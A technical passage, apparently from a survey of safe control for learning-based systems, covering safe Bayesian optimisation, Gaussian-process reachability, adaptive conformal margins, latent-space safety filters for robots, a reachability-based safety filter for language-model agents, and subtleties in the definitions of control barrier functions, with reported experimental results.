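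Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every test SafeOpt runs stays above the threshold and it finds a nearly optimal setting among those it can reach. If settings between 2 and 3 are unsafe, for example, SafeOpt cannot start at 1 and reach a better setting at 4, because it would have to test the unsafe settings in between. On recorded data from rats with spinal cord injuries, SafeOpt chose patterns of electrical stimulation, with the safety requirement that each pattern produce a sufficient muscle response. It explored much of the reachable set and very rarely chose an unsafe pattern, whereas a standard optimiser without the safety requirement soon chose one.

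The rule's main weakness is its reliance on the constant L. If the true slope is 4 and the engineer enters 2, the rule accepts settings up to twice as far away as it should. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants don't use L. One of them, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), accepts a setting if the lower confidence bound at that setting is above the threshold. Safety then depends entirely on how well the Gaussian process describes the real system.

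### Reachability with a learned disturbance bound

Each action of a moving machine affects its next state, so its safe set must also be invariant. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu et al., 2017) computes such a set by combining a Gaussian process with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The method starts with a rough model and treats the model's error as an unknown disturbance that depends on the state. The Gaussian process uses measurements to give an interval at each state that contains the disturbance with 95% probability. A grid solver then computes the safety value V against the worst disturbance in these intervals.

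The 95% applies to each state separately. If the errors at 100 grid points were independent, the probability that all 100 intervals are correct would be only 0.6%. Errors at neighbouring points are strongly correlated, which raises this probability, but it is still below 95%.

Fisac and colleagues show that a system can stay safe even if the intervals are wrong at some states. A system at V = 0.5 must pass through V = 0.3 before it can reach 0. If the intervals are correct everywhere on the contour V = 0.3, the safe policy can stop the system there, however wrong they are elsewhere. The probability that the intervals are correct on at least one such contour is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever, and the filter can take over when this bound gets too low. The bound took too long to compute in flight, partly because numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at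 once. The flight tests therefore used a local check, in which the safe policy takes over when the interval at the current state no longer looks reliable.

The tests used quadrotors that learned to fly up and down between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. In the first test, the learning controller began with all its weights at zero, so the vehicle fell until the safe policy stopped the fall. After a minute it was roughly following its target path, and it never crashed. In another test, the vehicle recomputed its safe set after only 10 seconds of data, and the new set was too large. The measured disturbances soon approached the edge of their intervals, and the local check kept the vehicle away from the ground until more data produced a better set. In a third test, the team switched on a fan that the model did not include. The vehicle avoided the disturbed air near the floor when it used the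 local check, but hit the ground repeatedly without it.

Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, replace the separate intervals with bounds that hold simultaneously at all states and controls, and they need no rough initial model. The computed set then lies inside the true one with a probability the engineer chooses. In one test with 100 measurements, they compared a bound that covers the whole continuous domain with one that covers only the solver's grid. The table gives the share of the truly safe states that each method recovered.

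| Chosen probability | Bound for the whole domain | Bound for the grid only |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.8% | 78.8% |
| 90% | 63.0% | 74.6% |
| 99% | 54.5% | 70.9% |
| 99.9% | 48.7% | 68.3% |

Raising the required probability from 90% to 99.9% shrinks the grid method's safe set by only about six percentage points. The whole-domain bound is much more cautious than necessary: when Oh and colleagues set the required probability to 50%, the bound held at every grid point with probability 99.7%. These probabilities were meaningful because the true dynamics were drawn from the same Gaussian process that the method assumes. For a real machine, their accuracy depends on how well that assumption holds.

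### Conformal calibration

*Conformal prediction* bounds the probability of large errors by a network without a model of the dynamics or of the network. Suppose a network predicts the worst future margin of a run, and an engineer scores each of 99 test runs by how much the network overestimated that margin. If the 90th smallest score is 0.4 m, the network will overestimate the margin of a new run by more than 0.4 m with a probability of at most 10%, so the engineer subtracts 0.4 m from its predictions.

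If the new run is of the same kind as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only 10 of those places are above the 90th. This requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the joint probability of the runs would be the same in any order. Exchangeability fails if the engineer tested on dry roads and the new run is on a wet one. It also fails for the successive states of a single run, since each state depends on the one before, and a filter changes which states come next. Even when it holds, the 10% is an average over all new runs, so the large errors may all occur near the boundary of the safe set, where they do the most harm.

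*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, drops exchangeability and corrects itself as data arrive. At each step it uses an error level α_t to choose a margin from past scores. After observing whether the latest error exceeded the margin, it updates the level:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where α is the target error rate, λ is a learning rate, and err_t is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers the level by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. The long-run share of misses therefore tends to α for any sequence of data.

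### Adaptive margins for a learned filter

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply this rule to a filter with a learned reachability value. The filter sees only images, which a network compresses into a short vector y. A second network, Q(y, u), estimates the safety value after action u. Once the next image arrives, the filter computes an updated value and records how far Q was too high. From these records it takes a margin q, and it accepts the main controller's next action only if

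Q(y, u) ≥ q + γε + (1 − γ)ℓ(y),

where ε is a small safety threshold. Otherwise it applies the learned safe policy. If there have been too many misses, q becomes infinite and the safe policy takes over regardless of Q.

In the first task, a simulated car moving at constant speed had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two round obstacles. The main controller did not account for the obstacles. Huriot and colleagues compared the adaptive filter (α = 0.2) with a fixed-threshold filter. In three of the four conditions, they added random changes to the speed, the steering or both, which were not part of the networks' training. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each. A violation is a step at which the learned safety value was at or below the threshold ε.

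| Condition | Violations: no filter | Violations: fixed | Violations: adaptive | Safe-policy steps: fixed | Safe-policy steps: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The adaptive filter had fewer violations in every condition, but it also intervened more often. Huriot and colleagues tested one fixed threshold, which they chose to balance safety and progress, so a higher one might have narrowed the difference in violations.

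The second task is stronger evidence. A car from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. Each filter had 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Violations | Safe-policy steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
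| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With α = 0.2, the adaptive filter had about a quarter as many violations as the fixed one, even though it used the safe policy slightly less and reached slightly more goals. The improvement therefore came from intervening at better moments. The car reached about five times as many goals with no filter as with either one.

In both tasks, Huriot and colleagues counted violations with the learned value function, which may be wrong, and did not report collisions. Their guarantee has the same limit because it bounds the share of steps at which the main controller's action leads to a learned value below the threshold. They call it soft for this reason.

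The guarantee also covers only an average over time. With α = 0.2, it allows about 200 misses in 1,000 steps, and these can cluster, for example as 20 in a row after 80 successes. At ten steps per second, those 20 misses last two seconds, while the car at 8 m and 10 m/s hits the wall in about one. A filter could also meet the target by refusing every action on four steps out of five and accepting anything on the fifth. Short runs have little protection. If the level starts at 0.2, the guarantee only limits the gap between the actual share of misses and the target to at most (0.8 + 0.05)/(0.05T) after T steps. This bound exceeds 1 for the first 16 steps and falls to about 0.03 after 600. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out a crash on step 10, which would end the run before later steps could restore the average.

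## Safe sets learned from images and text

Nearly every safe set described so far started from a safety margin that could be computed, such as the distance to a wall. A margin is harder to compute when a robot arm has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. It would depend on the position of every sweet, and the camera can't see inside the bag. Predicting a spill from first principles would also require a model of how the soft bag, the loose sweets and the gripper push on one another. But anyone can tell from a photograph of the table whether sweets have spilled.

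A method can learn the failure set by training a classifier on images that people have labeled as failures or not. A second network learns from recorded runs how the scene changes when the robot acts. Both networks are needed because, when a robot arm handles a bag of sweets, for example, the classifier alone detects a spill only once the sweets are on the table, but the arm has to slow down while they are still in the bag.

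### The latent safety filter

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) starts with a two-part *world model*. An encoder compresses the current observation, such as camera images and a robot arm's position readings, into a latent state z. A transition model then predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action. Both learn from recorded runs, and no one has to specify what the numbers in z mean.

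The failure classifier ℓ(z) plays the part of the safety margin. Training penalises it by

max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) for each safe image and max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) for each failure image.

If δ is 0.1, a safe image incurs no penalty when its score is at least 0.1, and a failure image incurs none when its score is at most −0.1. Without δ, the network could avoid every penalty by scoring all images zero.

Reachability analysis then takes place in the latent space. The safety value V(z) follows the same recursion as before, with z replacing the true state. If the world model's predictions are random, the recursion averages over the possible next latent states. Reinforcement learning solves the discounted version, using the world model as its simulator. Each training run starts from the encoding of a recorded observation and continues with predicted latent states, which researchers call *imagined*, so training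 causes no real spills. In one experiment the imagined runs lasted only 25 steps, because longer ones drift away from the recorded data.

When the robot operates, a switching filter accepts the proposed action if V at the predicted next latent state exceeds a small threshold, and otherwise applies the learned safety policy. On the robot arm, the filter ran this check 15 times a second.

### Cars, blocks and Skittles

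Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. They compared the results with the known safe set, computed by a grid solver. The latent filter, which took an image and the car's heading as input, had an F1 score of 0.984, and a filter trained on the true state scored 0.987. F1 is a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. From 250 starting states that were safe but required evasive action, the latent safety policy avoided the obstacle 240 times and the true-state policy 246 times.

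In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one run where both red blocks fell, the classifier flagged only the last frame, at step 28, but the value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

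The table compares 50 runs of an ordinary trained policy under different filters. The safety critic used the same world model and classifier.

| Filter | Green block lifted safely | Red block toppled | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, 10% risk threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, 5% risk threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

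The arm toppled a block in 10 runs with the latent filter and in 11 with the stricter critic, so the two were about equally safe. But the critic limited toppling mostly by preventing the arm from finishing the task.

In the test on a real arm, the robot had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data consisted of 1,000 runs with random actions, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets, with failures labelled by hand. To get a policy that was competent but dangerous, the team recorded demonstrations of lifting the bag from its closed end while its opening was secretly sealed. With the seal removed, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four runs lost a single Skittle. A good policy lost one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

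The same filter also worked on bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed on bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised them as similar bags while the transition model still predicted the motion of a Skittles bag. They also say their implementation has no formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong.

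### Imagined futures outside the training data

A filter of this kind can only avoid failures that its world model can predict, so the training data must include examples of them. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example in which no recorded run had entered a certain forbidden region. When they used the world model to predict a drive into it, the predicted car jumped from the edge of the region to a safe place elsewhere. The value function trained on such predictions rated driving towards the region as harmless.

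Checking whether the predicted image looks familiar doesn't catch this error, because the imagined car lands in an ordinary place and only the transition is suspicious. Seo and colleagues therefore train five to ten networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks' predictions are similar where data are plentiful and tend to differ where data are scarce.

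The measure of disagreement must exclude ordinary randomness. If a block may fall left or right with equal probability, well-trained networks all predict the same wide spread of outcomes. If the networks instead make confident but different predictions, their disagreement reflects a lack of knowledge. Seo and colleagues measure disagreement as the entropy of the pooled prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, which is zero in the first case and large in the second.

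Call this number w. The filter treats a transition as a failure when w exceeds a threshold w₀, so the margin becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(w₀ − w)},

where κ is a positive constant. Reachability then works as before, and the safety policy learns to steer away from known failures and from unfamiliar transitions alike. Conformal calibration on held-out runs sets w₀. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms: in new runs like the recorded ones, the filter will rarely call a familiar transition unfamiliar. It puts no limit on how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses, since there are no examples of those to calibrate on.

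When trained on 1,000 careful car runs and 50 random ones, the filter misclassified 30% of unsafe states as safe without the uncertainty term and 5% with it. With 500 random runs, the filter was equally accurate with or without the term, so the term matters most when data on unsafe states are scarce.

Seo and colleagues had a simulated arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three, in 1,000 runs per method. The failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the plain latent filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. The uncertainty-aware filter intervened in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the plain filter, and 8% of its runs timed out. On a real arm playing Jenga, they replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the plain filter and 8% with the uncertainty-aware one.

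Even the safety policy's own action can lead to an unfamiliar situation, for example because the camera view has changed completely. Seo and colleagues then stop the robot and call for a person. Stopping is sensible for a robot arm beside a Jenga tower, but a moving car can't simply halt its controller. Seo and colleagues also warn that a prediction can be wrong in familiar situations, where the networks may all make the same mistake.

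### A constraint set by an image

The filters above have one failure set, fixed during training. But a user may want a robot to sweep sweets away from one corner of a table today and into that corner tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user show the robot a picture of what must not happen.

The encoder turns the picture into a latent state z_c, and a further network, the *projector*, measures how similar the present state is to it. In the sign convention used here, the margin is

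ℓ(z; z_c) = s₀ − similarity(z, z_c),

so any state at least as similar to the picture as s₀ is a failure. To choose s₀, the user labels pairs of images as showing the same failure or not, and conformal calibration sets the threshold so that, say, 90% of new matching pairs will exceed it. Asking for 99% makes the failure set larger and the robot more cautious.

The value function takes both z and z_c as inputs. During training, the method picks random images from the recordings and treats each as the forbidden one, so a single network learns the safe sets for a family of constraints. The network learns from the similarity alone, and the filter applies the threshold only when it runs, so the threshold can be recalibrated without retraining.

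On the simulated car, with 50 different constraint images, AnySafe misclassified 8% of the unsafe states as safe. When Agrawal and colleagues skipped the projector and compared the world model's raw latent states, the figure was 48%. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle reached 4% on that obstacle, so AnySafe's flexibility reduced its accuracy somewhat. Calibrating the threshold for failure radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m worked as intended, giving average closest approaches of 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m.

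The team had a real robot arm sweep sweets across a table and replayed 30 runs that headed for the forbidden region. With AnySafe, fewer than 2% of the measured distances to the region fell below the threshold. AnySafe also handled a region that none of the fixed filters detected, which lay between two regions that each had their own fixed filter.

Users cannot specify just any constraint this way, because Agrawal and colleagues say that the constraint must be an image of a kind the world model saw in training. In both experiments, the projector learned similarity from labelled positions. A user can therefore move the forbidden region, but given a picture of a torn wrapper, the projector would presumably encode only the wrapper's position.

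### Safe and unsafe states with the same latent value

An encoder compresses its input by discarding information. Suppose the encoder for the braking car receives a single photograph, which shows the distance to the wall but not the speed. At 12 m, a car doing 5 m/s can stop with 9.5 m to spare and a car doing 15 m/s can't stop in time, but both have the same latent value. Any filter that reads only this value must produce the same output for both cars.

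Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* by certifying a latent value only if no unsafe state maps to it. If the car's top speed is 20 m/s, the certified values are the distances of at least 40 m. The rule is sound, but it would also keep a slow-moving car at least 40 m from the wall.

They then ask how accurate the latent model has to be. Let φ(z) be a barrier function that satisfies φ̇ ≥ −αφ under the latent model. Suppose the true motion of z differs from the model's prediction by at most γ, and φ has a slope of at most L. The true rate of change of φ can then be lower than predicted by at most Lγ, so

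φ̇ ≥ −αφ − Lγ.

When φ reaches −Lγ/α, the right side is zero, so φ cannot fall further. For example, with L = 1, γ = 0.2 and α = 2, φ can fall to −0.1 but no lower. The system stays safe if no unsafe state maps to a latent value with φ ≥ −0.1.

This margin covers errors in predicting z, but not differences in safety among states that share the same z. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) adds a second margin for those differences. The paper calls the set of states with the same latent value a *fibre* and picks a reference state on each one. The *fibre defect* is the largest amount by which true safety at any other state on the fibre falls below its value at the reference state. For the car photographed at 12 m, safety is 12 m in the reference state, where the car is parked, and −28 m at 20 m/s, so the defect is 40 m.

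Let h(x) be the true safety function and D the largest defect on any fibre that the system can reach. If φ is at most h at every reference state and the system starts with φ ≥ −Lγ/α, then

h(x) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

at all later times. The bound is negative, so it limits how unsafe the system can become without yet making it safe. To guarantee h ≥ 0, the filter has to enforce φ − Lγ/α − D as its barrier, and an engineer must check that this stricter function still satisfies the barrier inequality.

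Mootz and colleagues give an example in which the filter is useless even though the latent model is perfect. A hidden variable y starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and follows ẏ = 0.5 − ay, and true safety is 0.5 − 0.5y. If a is 0.8, y never exceeds 0.8, so safety stays at or above 0.1. If a is 0.25, y approaches 2 and safety tends to −0.5. If a is negative, y can grow without limit, and safety can fall without limit. In all three cases, the latent value and the barrier stay at 0.5, and γ is zero.

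In the last case, no function of the latent value can certify safety, and no monitor that sees only latent values and actions can detect the failure, because safe and unsafe runs produce identical records. The proof requires a hidden variable that grows, never affects the latent value, and has an unlimited effect on safety. The car's speed is a milder problem because it changes how far the car moves between frames, so an encoder that sees two frames can recover it.

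The severe case can arise in a system as familiar as a cart balancing a pole. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is, so an encoder can drop the cart's position and still predict the pole's motion perfectly. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with identical latent histories. One cart left the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other left at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

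They also trained 60 small encoders for the cart, half of them with an extra training term requiring that the cart's position be recoverable from z. The estimated fibre defect distinguished the better encoders, with a median of 0.03 for those trained with the extra term and 0.80 for the plain ones. The latent model's error did not, and on average it was larger for the encoders with the extra term. The estimated bound left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the term and for none of the 29 plain ones tested. All but one of the 60 controllers kept the cart on the track, so the extra term affected what the theory could certify but hardly changed how the carts behaved. The encoders received the true state as input, which a camera-based system doesn't have.

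### The maze study

Computing the fibre defect requires the true state. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) replace the defect with a measure that needs only logged actions labelled safe or hazardous. They group similar latent values and actions into cells. If a cell contains both safe and hazardous actions, a filter that gives one answer per cell must refuse the safe actions to refuse the hazardous ones. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that fall in these mixed cells. It is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while accepting no logged hazard.

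They used it to compare three ways to train with safety labels. The first trains a classifier on top of the planner's finished world model. The second includes the labels in training the world model itself, so that the planner and filter share a latent space shaped partly by safety. The third trains a separate encoder that only the filter uses.

The test used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze with one randomly placed block. The encoders received two camera frames and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images showed the block. An action counted as hazardous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. Conformal calibration set all three filters to accept about 2% of hazardous actions. The last three columns come from 150 runs with a planner, and the goal column counts only the 109 runs in which the goal was reachable.

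| Filter reads | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | – | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the others, and its planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter. A further test with 600 pairs of scenes showed why. The two scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, which made the same action hazardous in one and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent distinguished none of the pairs, because the world model had learned to ignore the block. Adding the labels to its training raised the share distinguished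 to only 10%, compared with 86% for the separate encoder.

All three filters kept the calibrated error rate within the 2% limit, but the one that used the planner's latent accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. It still met the limit because most hazards came from the walls, which it could detect from the ball's position.

The comparison has some limitations. With the separate encoder, the ball touched walls in 6% of runs, compared with 1% with the planner's latent. This difference may be partly because a ball that the filter has stopped can't hit anything. A classifier that read the true state refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder, so the figures also depend on how well each small classifier learned. The calibration used random actions, so the 2% limit doesn't strictly apply to actions chosen by the planner. Mootz and colleagues point out that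 they tested only one environment and one world model.

### Safety filters for language-model agents

An AI agent built on a language model has the same problem when its text has consequences. Most *guardrails* for such models block outputs they classify as harmful. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that blocking can itself cause harm. If an agent steering a car towards an obstacle refuses to answer, the car crashes.

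The ReGuard filter applies the reachability method to text. The true state is the state of the world, such as the car's position or the contents of a shopping cart. The agent receives only a written description of it, and the latent state is the language model's internal encoding of recent descriptions and actions. An action is text, which a program or a person turns into something physical. ReGuard defines failure by outcomes, regardless of wording. In driving, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and in shopping it is the budget minus the cart's total.

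Pandya and colleagues trained the filter by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model. A simulator carries out each text action and returns the new margin, and the model learns a value Q(z, u) with the discounted safety recursion. The model also generates the replacement text when Q indicates that a proposed action leads to failure. To keep that text fluent, the method combines the safety values with the original model's next-word probabilities. The filter needs only the proposed text from an agent, so it can supervise different agents.

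In the driving task, a model read a description of the road and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. When ReGuard chose every action, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did so in 39.5%, and a policy trained on the true state in 85.2%. The general-purpose models had no training on the task and date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones. ReGuard also recognised only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy would fail, so it often made the dangerous error of overestimating its ability to recover.

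A comparison with a conventional guardrail shows why looking ahead matters. Pandya and colleagues trained a monitor to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure, so in effect it learned only the constraint set. They paired it with a separate recovery policy, which did almost as well as the true-state policy when it drove all the time but helped little as a backup, because the monitor activated it too late.

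The shopping agent had to bring a cart's total under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and the untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded from five. Eight carts are too few to rank the methods.

In the third task the agent advised a driver, played by another language model, who could ignore the advice. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% without advice to 64.2% with it, and from 26.4% to 41.6% for a driver who listened only to urgent warnings. The filter learned to stress the danger to that driver and to write the safe action in capitals. Because the filter's prompt already contained the correct manoeuvre, computed from the true state, the experiment tested whether it could persuade a driver but not whether it could work out the manoeuvre itself.

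Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by its need for simulators with reliable outcome signals. A driving simulator registers every collision, and a shopping page shows the total price. For a chatbot that helps a child cook, a simulator would have to simulate how the child reacts to each sentence and what then happens in the kitchen, and recognise a metal bowl in the microwave as a failure.

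## Where the definitions disagree and fail

The braking car, 8 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, can't stop in time. In predictive control this state can still be feasible if the planning horizon is only one second and the plan has no terminal condition. In reinforcement learning the state is infeasible because no policy avoids the crash. In a paper on barrier functions it may belong to the "safe set" if the paper defines h = d.

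Ames and colleagues use "safe set" for the states with h ≥ 0, for any function h, and call the system safe with respect to this set if the policy keeps it there. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, call a set safe only if some Lipschitz policy (one with a bounded slope) keeps the system in it. Maghenem and Sanfelice (2022), in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, instead specify a set of allowed initial states and a failure set, and call the system safe if no trajectory leads from the first to the second. The meaning of "feasible" also varies. For example, *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (2026) applies it to controls, not states.

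| Literature | "Safe set" | "Feasible" |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier functions | The states with h ≥ 0, in some papers only if a Lipschitz policy keeps the system there | A control that satisfies the barrier inequality at the present state |
| Predictive control | In methods that learn from past runs, the recorded states in which a plan may end | A state from which the optimisation problem has a solution |
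| Reinforcement learning | In reachability methods, the states with a non-negative safety value | A state from which a given policy, or some policy, meets the task's constraints |

Yang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning papers define feasibility differently. In a 2021 paper by Ma and colleagues, a state is feasible under a policy if the accumulated cost stays within its limit. Yu and colleagues require the policy never to break a constraint, and Zheng and colleagues follow them. If a robot vacuum cleaner is allowed two bumps and hits one chair, its starting state is feasible by Ma's definition but infeasible by Yu's. These definitions all describe what happens when the machine runs, whereas feasibility in predictive control refers to the virtual-time constraint.

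Predictive control uses two stronger notions of feasibility that are easy to confuse. A problem is *persistently* (or *recursively*) feasible if the optimal solution always leads to a state where the problem has a solution again, and *strongly* feasible if every permitted solution does. Suppose the only condition is that the car's present state satisfies d ≥ v²/10. If the controller's objective favours the hardest braking, the car continues to satisfy the condition, so the problem is persistently feasible. But the condition also permits coasting, which can lead the car to violate it, so the problem is not strongly feasible. Endless feasibility of a state is as strict as strong feasibility, so a proof of persistent feasibility doesn't establish it.

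### Where the barrier inequality must hold

The definition of a CBF varies. All versions require that some control satisfy ḣ ≥ −α(h), but they differ on where this must hold. Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert (2025), in *Viscosity CBFs*, require it only where h is positive. Mestres and Cortés also require it on the boundary, as does *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026). Ames and colleagues require it throughout a region that contains the set, as does *On the Degree of Safety* (2026). *From Bundles to Backstepping* (2025) distinguishes a CBF on the set from a CBF on an open region around it.

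Outside the set, both h and α(h) are negative, so the inequality forces h to rise. Ames and colleagues consider this a practical benefit, because a system that noise has pushed out of the set then returns to it. But the car's maximal safe set can't have this property. With h = d − v²/10, full braking can at best hold h constant, so at 8 m and 10 m/s, where h is −2, no control makes it rise. This h is therefore a CBF on the set but not on a region around it. The same is true wherever the boundary of a maximal safe set lies strictly inside the constraint set. If the system could return from a state just outside the maximal safe set without breaking a constraint, that state would already belong to the set. A smaller set can allow a return. For example, at 19 m and 10 m/s, the car is 1 m short of the cautious set d ≥ v²/5, and full braking raises d − v²/5 at 10 metres per second.

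The choice of where the inequality ḣ ≥ −α(h) must hold can also decide whether the certificate proves safety. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, consider a point that moves left along a line at constant speed, ẋ = −1, with h = x³. The point soon leaves the set x ≥ 0. Yet the inequality holds at every state in the set, because ḣ = −3x², which equals −α(h) for the continuous, strictly increasing function α(h) = 3h^(2/3). Just outside the set, at x = −0.1, the inequality would require h to rise, but h falls.

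A theorem by Konda and colleagues implies that the gradient of h is allowed to vanish on the boundary if the inequality holds on an open region around the set. If the inequality holds only on the set, the proof also needs a nonzero gradient on the boundary. A Lipschitz α would at least keep every trajectory that starts with h positive inside the set, but 3h^(2/3) is not Lipschitz. Ames and colleagues note that an earlier statement of the main CBF theorem left out the gradient condition, although its proof relied on it.

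Some authors also call h a CBF before anyone has checked that it satisfies the inequality. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) calls such a function a *candidate* CBF and argues that merely assuming the inequality makes the safety theorem a tautology: the system is safe if some controller keeps it safe.

### Valid barriers without a safe policy

A valid CBF guarantees a suitable control at each state, but these controls may not combine into a usable policy. Hirsch and colleagues show this with a point on a line that must always move at full speed, ẋ = u with u either −1 or +1. The safe set is the interval from −1 to 1, and h = 1 − x². Moving towards zero gives ḣ = 2|x|, which is never negative, so h is a CBF for any α.

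According to the standard theorem, any Lipschitz policy that satisfies the inequality keeps the point in the interval. But the motor runs only at −1 or +1, and a continuous policy can't switch between them without passing through the values in between. It has to choose the same direction everywhere, which drives the point out of the interval. The theorem is still true, but no policy meets its conditions. The interval is control invariant, because the point can turn back whenever it nears an end, but it is not a safe set under Mestres and Cortés's definition. If the motor could also run at any speed between −1 and +1, the policy u = −x would work.

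In another of their examples, the supposed safe set is not even control invariant. The state is a point (x₁, x₂) in the plane, the set is the disc of radius 1, and h = 1 − x₁² − x₂². Inside the disc the point can only move vertically, at speed 1, so ẋ₁ = 0 and ẋ₂ = u with u = ±1. Outside, a pull towards the disc adds to this motion. Moving towards the horizontal axis gives ḣ = 2|x₂| inside the disc, so the inequality holds there with α(h) = h, and the pull makes it hold outside too. The disc is closed and bounded, and the gradient of h is nonzero on its edge, so h satisfies even the definition of Ames and colleagues.

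From any state strictly inside the disc, the point can move up and down forever without leaving. At x₁ = 0.6, for example, it has a vertical line of length 1.6 to move along. At (1, 0) the line has zero length, and the point leaves the disc because it can't stand still. After 0.1 seconds it is about 1.005 from the centre. The open disc, without its edge, is therefore control invariant, but the closed disc is not. A strict inequality would have excluded this h, because ḣ is zero at (1, 0) whether the point moves up or down.

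Hirsch and colleagues note that the result holds again if the dynamics are control-affine and the set of controls is convex. A set of controls is convex if it contains every value between any two of its members. Under both assumptions, the available velocities at each state also form a convex set, as Aubin and Cellina's viability theorem requires. The disc example has control-affine dynamics, but its set of controls is not convex. If u could take any value from −1 to +1, the point could rest at (1, 0) with u = 0. Spacecraft with on-off thrusters are a real example of nonconvex controls.

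Mestres and Cortés give an example in which the control can be any real number but the dynamics are not control-affine. The controls that keep the system from moving outwards fall into two separate ranges. Only the lower range exists where the first state variable is below 1, and only the upper range exists where it is above 2. No continuous policy can cross from one range to the other, even though the set is closed and bounded and, at every boundary state, some control satisfies the inequality strictly. For control-affine systems with unlimited controls, those two conditions guarantee that a Lipschitz safe policy exists.

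### Does every safe set have a barrier function?

Anyone who trains a network to represent h assumes that a suitable h exists. *Converse theorems* give conditions under which it does. The simplest case is a *compact* set, which for these systems means closed and bounded. Ames and colleagues state that if some policy keeps the system in a compact set described by h ≥ 0, and the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary, then h is itself a CBF on that set.

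The function α can be constructed from the safe policy. Let m(r) be the lowest value of ḣ under that policy among the states with h between 0 and r. Compactness makes m(r) finite, and Nagumo's condition makes m(0) nonnegative. Some class-K function α therefore satisfies α(r) ≥ −m(r) for every r, and with this α the inequality holds throughout the set.

On a compact set, any smooth function with the right sign and a nonzero gradient on the boundary can serve as a barrier function. The functions differ only in how steep α has to be. Konda and colleagues prove that a Lipschitz α exists if h is twice differentiable. The theorem assumes a safe policy, so it can't show that a proposed set is safe.

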